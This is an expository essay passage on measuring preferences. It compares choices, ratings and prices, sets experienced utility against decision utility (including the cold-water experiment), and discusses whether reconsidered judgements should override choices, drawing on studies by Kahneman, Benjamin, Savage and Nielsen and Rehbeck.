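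The method also mattered more for students who did badly on a test of reflective thinking. When students could see all sixteen lotteries, those who did well on the test found the best one about equally often by choice (88%), rating (87%) and pricing (84%). Those who did badly found it 62% of the time by choice, 57% by rating and 53% by pricing, and they ended up with clearly worse lotteries when they rated or priced. This suggests that choice helps mainly by sparing people extra work, since a student who has struggled to find the best lottery can stop there instead of rating or pricing the other fifteen.

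Some students still used prices only to choose one lottery, giving it a high price and all the others the same low price. Eight of the 40 most reflective students did exactly this, and others came close. It was a sensible way to win $20, but it gave no information about how they compared the other fifteen lotteries. Prices stated one at a time were worse at identifying the best lottery but somewhat better at tracking the value of the whole set. The median correlation between a student's prices and the lotteries' expected values was 0.63 when the student priced them singly and 0.56 when the student priced them together. Which method is more accurate therefore depends partly on whether the goal is to find the best option or to compare them all.

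### Prices and votes with a known value

Because these prices were imaginary, Schneider and colleagues ran a further study in which 60 students might actually have to pay for a lottery. Their prices tracked expected value more closely than before, with median correlations of 0.75 and 0.64, but the students were no better at putting the highest price on the best lottery. The comparison is rough because this group was smaller and contained relatively few of the most reflective students.

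Evidence also suggests that real payments create mistakes. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2012) used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme to measure the value of a card that participants could exchange for $2. The right answer was therefore $2, but the scheme failed to recover it. Cason and Plott traced the errors to participants who had misunderstood the rules, and concluded that economists shouldn't assume that choices reveal preferences. This conclusion is striking because Plott has long defended the idea of settled preferences. Misunderstanding is probably not the only cause, though, because other researchers have found a gap between buying and selling prices even among people who evidently understood the scheme.

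Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick's *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation* (2026) reports that people asked more for an item of fixed, known value when the highest possible offer was larger. In theory the range of offers should make no difference. The result fits the pull towards the middle of the range in Shubatt and Yang's model.

Choice does well in such checks when the question is simple. *Contingent valuation* surveys ask people what they would pay for things that have no market, such as a cleaner river. *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms* compares several ways of asking, using goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. People made the fewest errors when they said yes or no to a stated cost, and whether they really had to pay made no systematic difference.

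People do much worse when they have to choose between goods with several features. In *Discrete Choice under Oaths*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) gave people known values and found that they chose the option that paid the most only 56% of the time when payments were hypothetical and 60% when they were real. *Are choice experiments reliable?* also reports that people often failed to maximise their earnings in such choices, and that paying them helped little. This weakens the argument that choices deserve trust because they have consequences.

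Mezzadri and Woodford found that people compare options feature by feature, with distortions and random errors, even in tasks where personal preference plays no part. If people use similar shortcuts when their choices involve taste, the known-value experiments are a reasonable guide to how they choose flats or jobs, even though the tasks amount to arithmetic. The experiments still can't show how much worse people do when they must also decide what to value.

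### Predicting which snack people will pick

The other check uses people's own tastes. In *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) had hungry volunteers value 144 snacks on a scale from 0 to 4 and then make 300 choices between pairs of them. Everyone saw the same scale, but its meaning differed between three groups. One group rated how much they would like to eat each snack, with nothing at stake. A second gave the same ratings, knowing that they might receive the higher-rated of two snacks drawn at random. The third stated how many dollars they would pay for each snack, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme.

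Hascher and colleagues counted a choice as correctly predicted when the person picked the snack she had valued more. Ratings with nothing at stake predicted 78.4% of choices, ratings with a snack at stake 76.1%, and prices 71.8%. Prices did significantly worse than either kind of rating, and the two kinds of rating didn't differ significantly. This result should surprise anyone who distrusts ratings made with nothing at stake. It also surprised the researchers, who had expected ratings with a snack at stake to predict best.

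A second experiment, held online with 80 foods and 200 choices, gave weaker results. The figures were 73.6%, 73.2% and 71.3%. The overall difference between the groups was significant only when the researchers left out pairs that a person had valued equally. Unpaid ratings did at least as well as prices in both experiments, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

People generally spent longer on prices than on ratings, so they didn't seem to be careless about them. Hascher and colleagues think the problem is that the prices were too close together. In the first experiment, the average price was only $1.09 on a scale that went up to $4, and each person's prices varied much less than their ratings did. If someone would pay $1.00 for crisps and $1.10 for a biscuit, a small change in either price can reverse their order. When the researchers left out pairs with values within 0.5 of each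 other, the groups in the first experiment came closer together, at 84.9%, 83.9% and 82.4%. Leaving out such pairs barely changed the gap in the second experiment, so the closeness of prices can't be the full explanation. Some people may also have thought about what the snacks cost in a shop.

A stated price can predict whether someone will buy a biscuit for $2, which a liking rating can't. The experiment didn't test purchases like this. Participants rated how much they would like to eat each snack and then said which of two they would prefer to eat, which are close to being the same question. The results give ratings some priority for predicting choices between snacks, but a shopkeeper setting prices might need people's stated prices instead.

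### Choosing, rating and squeezing

Ratings also compared well with a measure that requires physical effort. Researchers offered 19 people combinations of money for themselves and money for a charity, with each amount between €0 and €100. Participants rated how much they wanted each combination, knowing the rating would not affect what they won. They also squeezed a handgrip, and their chance of winning equaled the force they used as a share of their maximum. Finally, they made 200 choices between pairs of combinations.

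The formula that best described all three kinds of answer was:

V = (α × G^δ + (1 − α) × D^δ)^(1/δ)

G is the person's own gain, D is the donation, and α is the weight she gives to herself. The exponent δ controls how much the larger of the two sums dominates. At δ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, and larger values of δ favour unequal combinations.

People appeared about as generous when they rated, with nothing at stake, as when they had to choose or squeeze. The average value of α was 0.58 for choices, 0.58 for ratings and 0.56 for squeezing. Ratings predicted 78% of choices and squeezing predicted 77%. Values inferred from the choices themselves predicted 84%, which is about the best one could hope for.

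However, the exponent δ did differ, averaging 1.10 for choices, 1.60 for ratings and 1.98 for squeezing. Methods that agree about how selfish someone is can therefore still disagree about which of two options she prefers. For example, someone with an α of 0.58 might compare €50 for each side with €100 for the charity alone. The even split is worth 50 whatever the exponent. The €100 donation is worth 45 with the exponent from choices, so she should prefer the split, but 58 with the exponent from ratings, so she should prefer the donation.

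The experiment can't show which exponent is right. Large sums may excite people and distort their ratings and squeezes, or choices may understate a real liking for large sums because each choice involves four numbers at once. The sample was also small, and each person did all three tasks, which may have encouraged consistency.

### Sensitivity and noise

*Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023) gives a more mechanical reason why ratings and choices differ, which is that choice responds more sharply to differences in value and ratings are sometimes noisier. In its simulations and experiments, more people favoured the better of two options when they chose than when they rated.

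Suppose someone values one hotel at 6.3 and another at 6.1, but has to rate them in whole numbers on a nine-point scale. She rates both 6, though she can still choose the first over the second. A hundred people like her would produce a clear majority for the first hotel when choosing and a hundred ties when rating, even though their preferences are the same in both tasks. A finer scale would remove many of the ties. According to *Task Sensitivity and Noise*, the gap between choices and ratings also depends on what the rating question asks, how far apart the options are, and whether people see them together.

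A difference between choices and ratings isn't always a conflict. If 80% of people choose one hotel over another and only 60% rate it higher, the ratings may just be a noisier measure of the same preference. But noise that favours neither hotel can only shrink a majority, so it couldn't explain why most people chose one hotel and most rated the other higher.

Choice is also not always the less noisy method. In *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, Hey, Morone and Schmidt compared choices between pairs of gambles with buying prices, selling prices and sums that people considered equal to a gamble. They found choice relatively inefficient, but suggested that economists might still do better to use it because the other methods were more biased. Accepting more noise for less bias is reasonable if one can ask enough questions, since random errors tend to cancel out over many answers and a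 bias does not. But Hey and colleagues did not tell participants how much to dislike risk, so, unlike Huber and colleagues, they had no known answers against which to measure the bias.

### Why predicting choices can't vindicate choice

Testing how well ratings and prices predict choices is a fair way to compare the two if the aim is to predict choices. It can't show that choices are accurate, because it scores ratings and prices by how well they agree with choices. When a volunteer rated the biscuit above the crisps and then picked the crisps, Hascher and colleagues recorded a failed prediction. But she may have pressed the wrong key, or picked the crisps because the bag looked bigger. As Polania et al. (2019) point out, neither the person deciding nor the experimenter can directly observe the true values behind ratings and choices.

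The ski trips show that scoring answers by how well they predict choices could be misleading. Choices and ratings both gave too much weight to bad features, while matching gave them roughly the right weight. If Huber and colleagues had ignored the bars and scored ratings and matching against the students' choices, the error in those choices would have raised the score for ratings and lowered it for matching. To find out whether people choose their snacks well, an experimenter has to predict something other than another choice, such as how much people enjoy eating what they picked.

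## Should how an outcome feels count for more than whether it was chosen?

Enjoyment can show that someone picked the wrong snack only if enjoying it matters more than having chosen it. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue for judging some choices by how their outcomes feel. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists now use the word for the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which Kahneman and colleagues call decision utility. They call Bentham's kind experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an outcome feels while someone lives through it.

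One example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, and he is as likely to use that toaster as the other. His choices give both toasters the same decision utility, although one of them hurts him.

Economists left experience out for two reasons. They thought that nobody could measure it, and that choices already reflected it, since sensible people choose what they will enjoy. The toasters are an extreme counterexample to the second reason. Kahneman and colleagues answer the first by saying that pain is no more private than the loudness of a noise, which psychologists routinely measure by asking people.

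Stated prices also measure decision utility. So when a person's choice and price disagree, her experience could in principle decide between them from outside.

### Adding up moments

A person can report the instant utility of a single moment as it happens. But an operation or a holiday lasts longer, so someone has to combine the reports. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give the example of a series of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, total suffering is a sum.

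*Back to Bentham?* generalises this to a rule called temporal integration:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the rating at time t, where zero means the moment is neither good nor bad. The function v turns ratings into amounts we can add, and v(0) = 0. If v leaves the ratings as they are, ten minutes of pain at level 4 are exactly as bad as twenty minutes at level 2.

Apart from a technical condition, the rule follows from three assumptions:

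- Adding a neutral period to an experience changes nothing.
- Raising the rating of any moment never makes the whole experience worse.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

The last assumption requires ratings that capture every effect of earlier and expected events on the present moment. For example, a long walk may be pleasant after a morning at a desk but miserable after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the ratings should already reflect this, because the walker who has played tennis will report feeling worse. The rule also needs a person to use the scale in the same way throughout, which is doubtful when comparing her feelings as a baby with her feelings as an adult.

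Under the rule, the order and date of experiences make no difference, so an hour of pain next year counts as much as an hour today. Someone may still prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if the moments in both add up to the same total. The rule doesn't count that preference, but a person who holds it wants something besides good feelings. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has already judged that feelings are a relevant standard, so the mathematics describes how to count experience but doesn't establish that experience should override choice.

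### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, looked for a choice that is wrong by almost any standard. They had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice, using a different hand each time. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the student then kept his hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. Students recorded their discomfort throughout on a meter from 0 to 14, and after 60 seconds their ratings averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one.

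The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long trial. In a repeat of the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 did.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short trial plus more, so nobody who wanted to minimise pain would pick it. This doesn't depend on the disputed details of the integration rule, since an extra 30 seconds of pain can't raise the total whatever form v takes. The students mentioned no advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that the students would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds to stay in slowly warming water. They conclude that choosing the long trial was a mistake.

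The mistake seems to come from how people remember. Their later judgement of an unpleasant episode roughly follows the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignores its length. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who felt little or no relief. *Back to Bentham?* describes a similar result in a trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. For half of them, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than the examination itself. Those patients remembered the procedure as less bad than the other patients did.

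Afterwards, the students on average rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, in line with their choices, so these ratings didn't expose the mistake. Only the ratings they made during the trials conflicted with their choices. Anyone who relies on satisfaction scores given afterwards, including developers who train AI systems on them, could miss similar mistakes.

### Can a defender of choice explain the cold water?

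One reply is that people live with a memory for much longer than they spend in cold water. The integration rule can include this effect, because remembering is also an experience. For the students who felt clear relief, discomfort fell from about 8.5 to 4.4 in the last 30 seconds. If it fell steadily, and if meter readings can be added, those 30 seconds contributed roughly 190 point-seconds of extra pain. A better memory would offset that if it made about twenty later recollections, each lasting ten seconds, one point less unpleasant.

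Few students seem likely to think about cold water that often. Kahneman and colleagues also reject this explanation of the choices. They think the students disliked one memory less and trusted it, without deciding to suffer for a better memory. One student, after comparing how long the trials had lasted, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

The reply works better in medicine, where a bad memory might stop a patient from coming back for an examination she needs. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain if their patients will then judge the whole episode less bad. Consent doesn't settle the question, because patients may answer differently before and after the experience. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that patients who had been through both versions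 would generally ask for the longer one again. Both answers are choices, made by patients who either understand what they are refusing or have experienced what they are accepting.

A defender of choice could also argue that the students' choices are not good evidence of their preferences. Economists who defer to people's judgement about their own lives usually make an exception when people have the facts wrong, and many of these students wrongly believed that the long trial had hurt less. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people who instead compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always choose the short one.

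This is probably the best response, but it requires the major concession that the analyst can't decide which choices to disregard without some evidence about experience. She needed the meter readings to know that the students were wrong.

### Choosing what one does not expect to enjoy most

The cold-water students thought they were picking the less unpleasant trial. But Christopher Hsee, who ran the experiment with the music dictionaries, has also studied people who choose one option while predicting that they would enjoy the other more. He attributes this to "lay rationalism", in which people give too little weight to how they expect to feel and too much to things that look like solid reasons, such as the size of a payoff or a feature with a number attached. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, add that people usually compare options side by side but then live with only one of them.

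One scenario from this research offers a choice between a higher income and a lower one that is still more than other people earn. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave Cornell University students a similar scenario. Among those who expected one option to make them happier than the other, 55% would choose the higher income, but only 43% thought they would be happier with it.

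Benjamin and colleagues asked 2,699 people about 13 such decisions in all. Besides the students, they surveyed patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver and a representative sample of American adults. One question offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with time for 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with time for six. People said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. The table shows the students' answers to this question and five others, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

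| Option A | Option B | Chose the option they expected to be happier with | Chose A, happier with B | Chose B, happier with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Apple | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Higher income | Earning more than others | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Saving the airfare | Thanksgiving with family | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Higher income | More sleep | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Highly selective college | More sociable college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
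| Internship that helps a career | Interesting internship | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Across all the surveys, choice and predicted happiness agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements were mostly in one direction, so careless answers are unlikely to explain them. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

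The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status best explained the choices that predicted happiness didn't. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41% on average. For the internships, though, the figure rose from 24% to 37%.

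These choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap. When different people answered each question, the average gap fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

### Where young doctors want to train

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students about a choice with serious consequences. The students had recently submitted their rankings of the hospital programmes where they would like to do their residency, a period of training that lasts three to seven years. A central system then matches students to programmes, using a procedure that gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences.

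For each of their top four programmes, students predicted their happiness on a typical day and their satisfaction with life. They also placed the programme on a "ladder" from the worst possible life to the best. When two programmes had different scores, the one the student had ranked higher also scored higher 71% of the time for happiness, 77% for life satisfaction and 80% for the ladder. Judgements about life as a whole therefore matched students' choices more often than predictions of daily mood did.

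The students had also rated each programme from 1 to 100 on features such as prestige. The researchers estimated how much weight each feature carried in the submitted rankings and in the three predictions. A weight of 2.5 means that ten more points on a feature multiply the odds of ranking a programme above another by about 1.3.

| Feature | Submitted ranking | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
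|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Desirable for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The submitted rankings imply that ten extra points of desirability for a partner make up for losing about 16 points of social life. The ladder implies that they make up for about three, and predicted happiness implies less than two. Two measures can agree on most pairs and still imply very different trade-offs, because they agree easily when one programme is better in nearly every way but disagree when a student has to give up one good thing for another.

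Large differences in the trade-offs remained even when the researchers took later happiness into account. Students might accept a miserable residency for the sake of a happy career, so the researchers also asked about happiness in the first ten years of work, in the rest of the career and after retirement. They combined these answers with happiness during the residency, using the weights that best fit the rankings.

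### Mistakes or other aims?

Hsee would see many of these choices as mistakes. In his view, the student who ranks a famous hospital first has let prestige distract her from the life she will lead there. But the results fit equally well with people knowingly choosing something other than what would feel best, because they want more than to feel good. A student makes no mistake if she expects to be a little less happy at a hospital but picks it because her husband can find work nearby.

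Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about choosing an option they didn't expect to make them happiest. Only 7% called the choice a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret it. Many mentioned the happiness of family and friends, or long-term goals. This is only modest evidence against Hsee's reading, because people may not recognise a mistake or want to admit one. The weight given to a partner's wishes is better evidence, because concern for someone else is an ordinary reason to give up some happiness. Prestige is harder to classify, because a student may value it for itself or may wrongly expect it to matter to her every day.

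Both studies compared choices with predicted feelings, and predictions can be wrong too. Benjamin and his colleagues cite evidence that social life is more closely related to people's actual happiness than to the happiness they expect. If the same is true of young doctors, their choices differ even more from how they will actually feel than from how they predict they will feel.

### Getting used to things

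Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue for measuring experience directly because people make mistakes when they predict it. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. When asked what it would be like to be paraplegic, most people seem to imagine the tragedy of becoming paraplegic instead of an ordinary day years later. That error would affect the price they put on avoiding paralysis, but not reports from people who live with paralysis.

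But adaptation also counts against treating experience as the final authority. Suppose a woman who lost the use of her legs ten years ago now feels as good, moment by moment, as she did before. By the integration rule, her present life is no worse for the injury. Yet she might still accept a painful operation to walk again, and she knows far better than any healthy forecaster what her days are like. Someone who trusts experience can reply that she may be overestimating how much happier walking would make her. That is a fair reply if she wants the operation in order to be happier, but it doesn't address her reason if she wants to walk for its own sake.

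### Can ratings of feelings be added?

Temporal integration also requires more information than people may be able to give on a rating scale. Suppose someone rates the two hours of one afternoon 9 and 1, and the two hours of another 6 and 6. The second afternoon has the higher total, 12 to 10. But if her pleasure grows with the square of her rating, the first has the higher total, 82 to 72. Her ratings order the hours correctly in both cases, so the order alone doesn't show which total is right. The function v is meant to correct the ratings, but analysts must first work out what v is.

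The same arithmetic applies if the numbers come from four people instead of four hours. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang have raised this objection to studies that compare the average happiness of different groups. Comparing people adds another problem, because one person's 6 may be another's 8.

Kahneman and colleagues reply that people's reports of sensations such as sweetness and electric shock follow similar curves. In one group of colonoscopy patients, an observer's estimates of pain also predicted the patients' later evaluations well, with a correlation of 0.71. These findings suggest that people share a rough scale, though its steps may not be equal. Comparing two options for the same person avoids the differences between people, and the cold-water result doesn't depend on equal steps.

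Comparing the bets by how they feel requires knowing how many times better one win feels than another. Suppose that losing feels neutral and only the pleasure of winning counts. H offers 28 chances in 36 of winning $10, and L offers 3 in 36 of winning $100. L then gives more pleasure on average only if winning $100 feels more than 9.3 times as good as winning $10. Someone who rates the smaller prize at 4 on a ten-point scale can't report that, because the scale stops at 10. H would come out ahead on her ratings however she felt about $100.

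### Wanting more than to feel good

Even a perfect measure of feelings would not show whether feelings are what people want. Benjamin and colleagues asked some students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or in 1990, and which would make them happier. Most favoured 1990 on both questions. But among those whose answers differed, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. The same pattern appeared when students compared a world in which women had gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they had not. Some preferred the world with the freedoms even though they thought they would be happier in the one without them.

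How an outcome feels is a good reason to overrule a choice when the person wanted only to feel better, as was presumably the case with the cold water. It is a much weaker reason when a student ranked a hospital first for her husband's sake.

Even where feelings should count for more than choice, other people need not have the right to decide. Kahneman and colleagues say they are not defending paternalism. They reject only the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, and think the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are better reasons to leave people alone. A doctor could accept all their evidence about memory and still let the patient choose the longer procedure.

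## Should a considered judgement override a choice?

A doctor who would never overrule a patient can still ask her to reconsider. If the patient has chosen surgery but said she would pay more for physiotherapy, the doctor can show her both answers, explain why they conflict and ask which she stands by. On one view, her considered answer has more authority than either earlier one, whichever it agrees with.

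This view doesn't favour choice in advance. The woman who chooses H over L but asks $7 for H and $12 for L may see that her answers together imply that $7 is better than $12. She can then switch her choice to L, change her prices so that H's is higher, or leave everything as it is. Which answer people give up matters more than how often they revise. If most people in her position kept their choices and changed their prices, that would be a good reason to trust choices more, while the opposite pattern would be a reason to trust prices.

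### Savage's second thoughts

The best-known revision of this kind is by Leonard Savage, an American statistician and a founder of modern decision theory. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose one gamble from each of two imaginary pairs. In the version Savage later published, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2 offers a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second pair, Gamble 3 offers an 11% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 offers a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage, like many people since, preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

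His own theory forbids that combination. He saw why when he imagined each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so by Savage's sure-thing principle they should make no difference to his decision. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. Savage decided that he would rather have $500,000 than ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error". Switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have been just as consistent with the principle,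 so he had to consult his own taste again to decide which choice to change.

In 1977 John Harsanyi turned a similar idea into a standard for judging welfare. He defined a person's manifest preferences as those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thought that only true preferences should count, and philosophers still defend versions of this view, as in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025). But nobody can observe what someone would want if she reasoned perfectly. Experimenters can only help people reason a little better and see which choices they change.

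### Who accepts Savage's principle?

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. When they answered again, few changed their minds, and breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

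*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, in which participants read the arguments for and against the principle before deciding. Participants rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, but in Allais's problem most chose as the principle requires. Their ratings and choices could therefore conflict even after they had read the arguments.

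The first experiment was small and its gambles were imaginary, but researchers have since repeated it with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's case. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's case. The number who obeyed hardly changed, from 87 to 86, but the violations became less random. At first, they were split about evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, for which there is no obvious argument. By the end, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite one.

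This suggests that reflection removes inconsistencies people can't give a reason for and preserves, or even creates, those they can, which would be a point in its favour. However, between a third and a half of these people also moved towards whichever position the argument they read supported, so someone who had read the other argument might have reached a different considered judgement.

### Letting people pick their own rules

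Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which principles they wanted to follow, rather than using arguments. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules that could make decisions for them. Under transitivity, for example, if someone had picked lottery A over B and B over C, a computer would pick A over C for them. Anyone who turned down a rule would make that decision themselves. Real money was at stake, so people had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with.

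About 85% accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just accepting whatever an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A in the same situation. Only about 10% accepted these.

People then made 33 choices between lotteries in which earlier research had shown that people tend to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed each person every conflict between her choices and a rule she had accepted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

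| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Dominance means taking the lottery that gives the better chance of beating any prize. Independence means that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. Savage's sure-thing principle is based on much the same idea.

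People gave up their choices more than three times as often as they gave up the six main rules. This is awkward for the view that a person's choices settle what she prefers. A defender of that view might answer that accepting a rule was also a choice, with money at stake, but she then has to say which choice should win. Nielsen and Rehbeck favour the later one because people had more information by then, with the rule and the choices that broke it shown on the same screen.

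Better information may not have moved them, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. In 31% of conflicts with independence, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They did the same in 31% of conflicts with the opposite rule, which hardly anyone could have a good reason to follow. Only a quarter of the participants had accepted that rule, and they may have been paying less attention than the rest. Still, some people seem to change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted.

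Other online results support the same conclusion. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about as likely to do either. People who changed their choices also took less time before their first click, 28 seconds compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick answer may indicate a strong preference. But if these revisions came from careful thought, one would expect reflective people to make more of them.

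### Reconsidering a pension

Benjamin, who also worked on the surveys of choice and predicted happiness, took a different approach with Fontana and Kimball, showing people pairs of their own answers without naming any principle. They had 596 Cornell students make imaginary investment decisions for retirement. The same plans appeared in seven formats, sometimes as a gamble in two stages and sometimes as a single gamble with the same overall odds. The format strongly affected the students' choices. In one pair, 25% chose a certain plan when they saw two stages, but 43% did when they saw one.

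When a student's answers conflicted, the screen showed both, with a question about whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change either answer to match the other, keep both or swap both. Some screens showed answers that already agreed, to find out how often people change an answer just because someone asks. Of the students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 repeated the procedure.

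Among those 237, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. Circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When shown conflicting answers, students made them consistent 46% of the time, but they changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time.

Benjamin and colleagues also looked at which way students changed their answers. They had thought that students might return to the answer they gave in the simpler format, which would have let an adviser ask every question in that format alone. To their surprise, they found no sign of this, and none of the seven formats reliably gave the answers that students would settle on. All seven asked for choices, so the result is not evidence about prices. But it is a reason not to assume that people who reconsider will return to the answer they gave under whichever way of asking looks simplest.

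One kind of inconsistency persisted, in which some students chose differently at a later stage depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, so some of these students may want to choose this way.

If the students were finding out what they had wanted all along, their final answers should match across the two sessions more often than their first answers. Benjamin and colleagues found only a small improvement, from 68.1% agreement for first answers to 72.2% for final answers. Most students saw different sums of money in the second session, which could explain some of the disagreement, but among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% for first answers to 77.7% for final answers.

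When students revised an inconsistency, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that these students had come to understand their preferences better, but someone who thinks people construct their preferences when asked would take it literally.

### When a choice conflicts with a price

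None of this evidence involves a conflict between a choice and a price, as the case of H and L does. Ordóñez, Mellers and colleagues (1995), in *Are preference reversals reduced when made explicit?*, studied reversals between response modes directly. But a fall in the number of reversals wouldn't in itself be a reason to favour choice, and wanting to be consistent isn't always enough to eliminate reversals. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, offered people money to rank gambles in the same order by different methods, including ratings and prices, and the reversals persisted.

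The clearest evidence on which answer people revise is still that those who lose money through their reversals become consistent mainly by lowering their prices for L. This is only modest support for choice, because losing money isn't the same as reconsidering. A better test would show people their choice and both prices on one screen, impose no penalty, ask which answer they want to keep and repeat the question a month later. If most people kept the choice, even when the screen listed the prices first, choice would have a much stronger claim to priority.

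### The rational agent inside

Economists who use considered judgement to correct people's choices sometimes call this preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can study the shell, but purifiers simply assume that there is an agent inside with consistent preferences.

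One of their examples is an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low, and better reasoning may not produce either figure. In another example, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Nobody can say at what time of day the inner agent would choose, or whether it would prefer an unhealthy snack.

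Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, but there is no such ranking for mugs, or for H and L.

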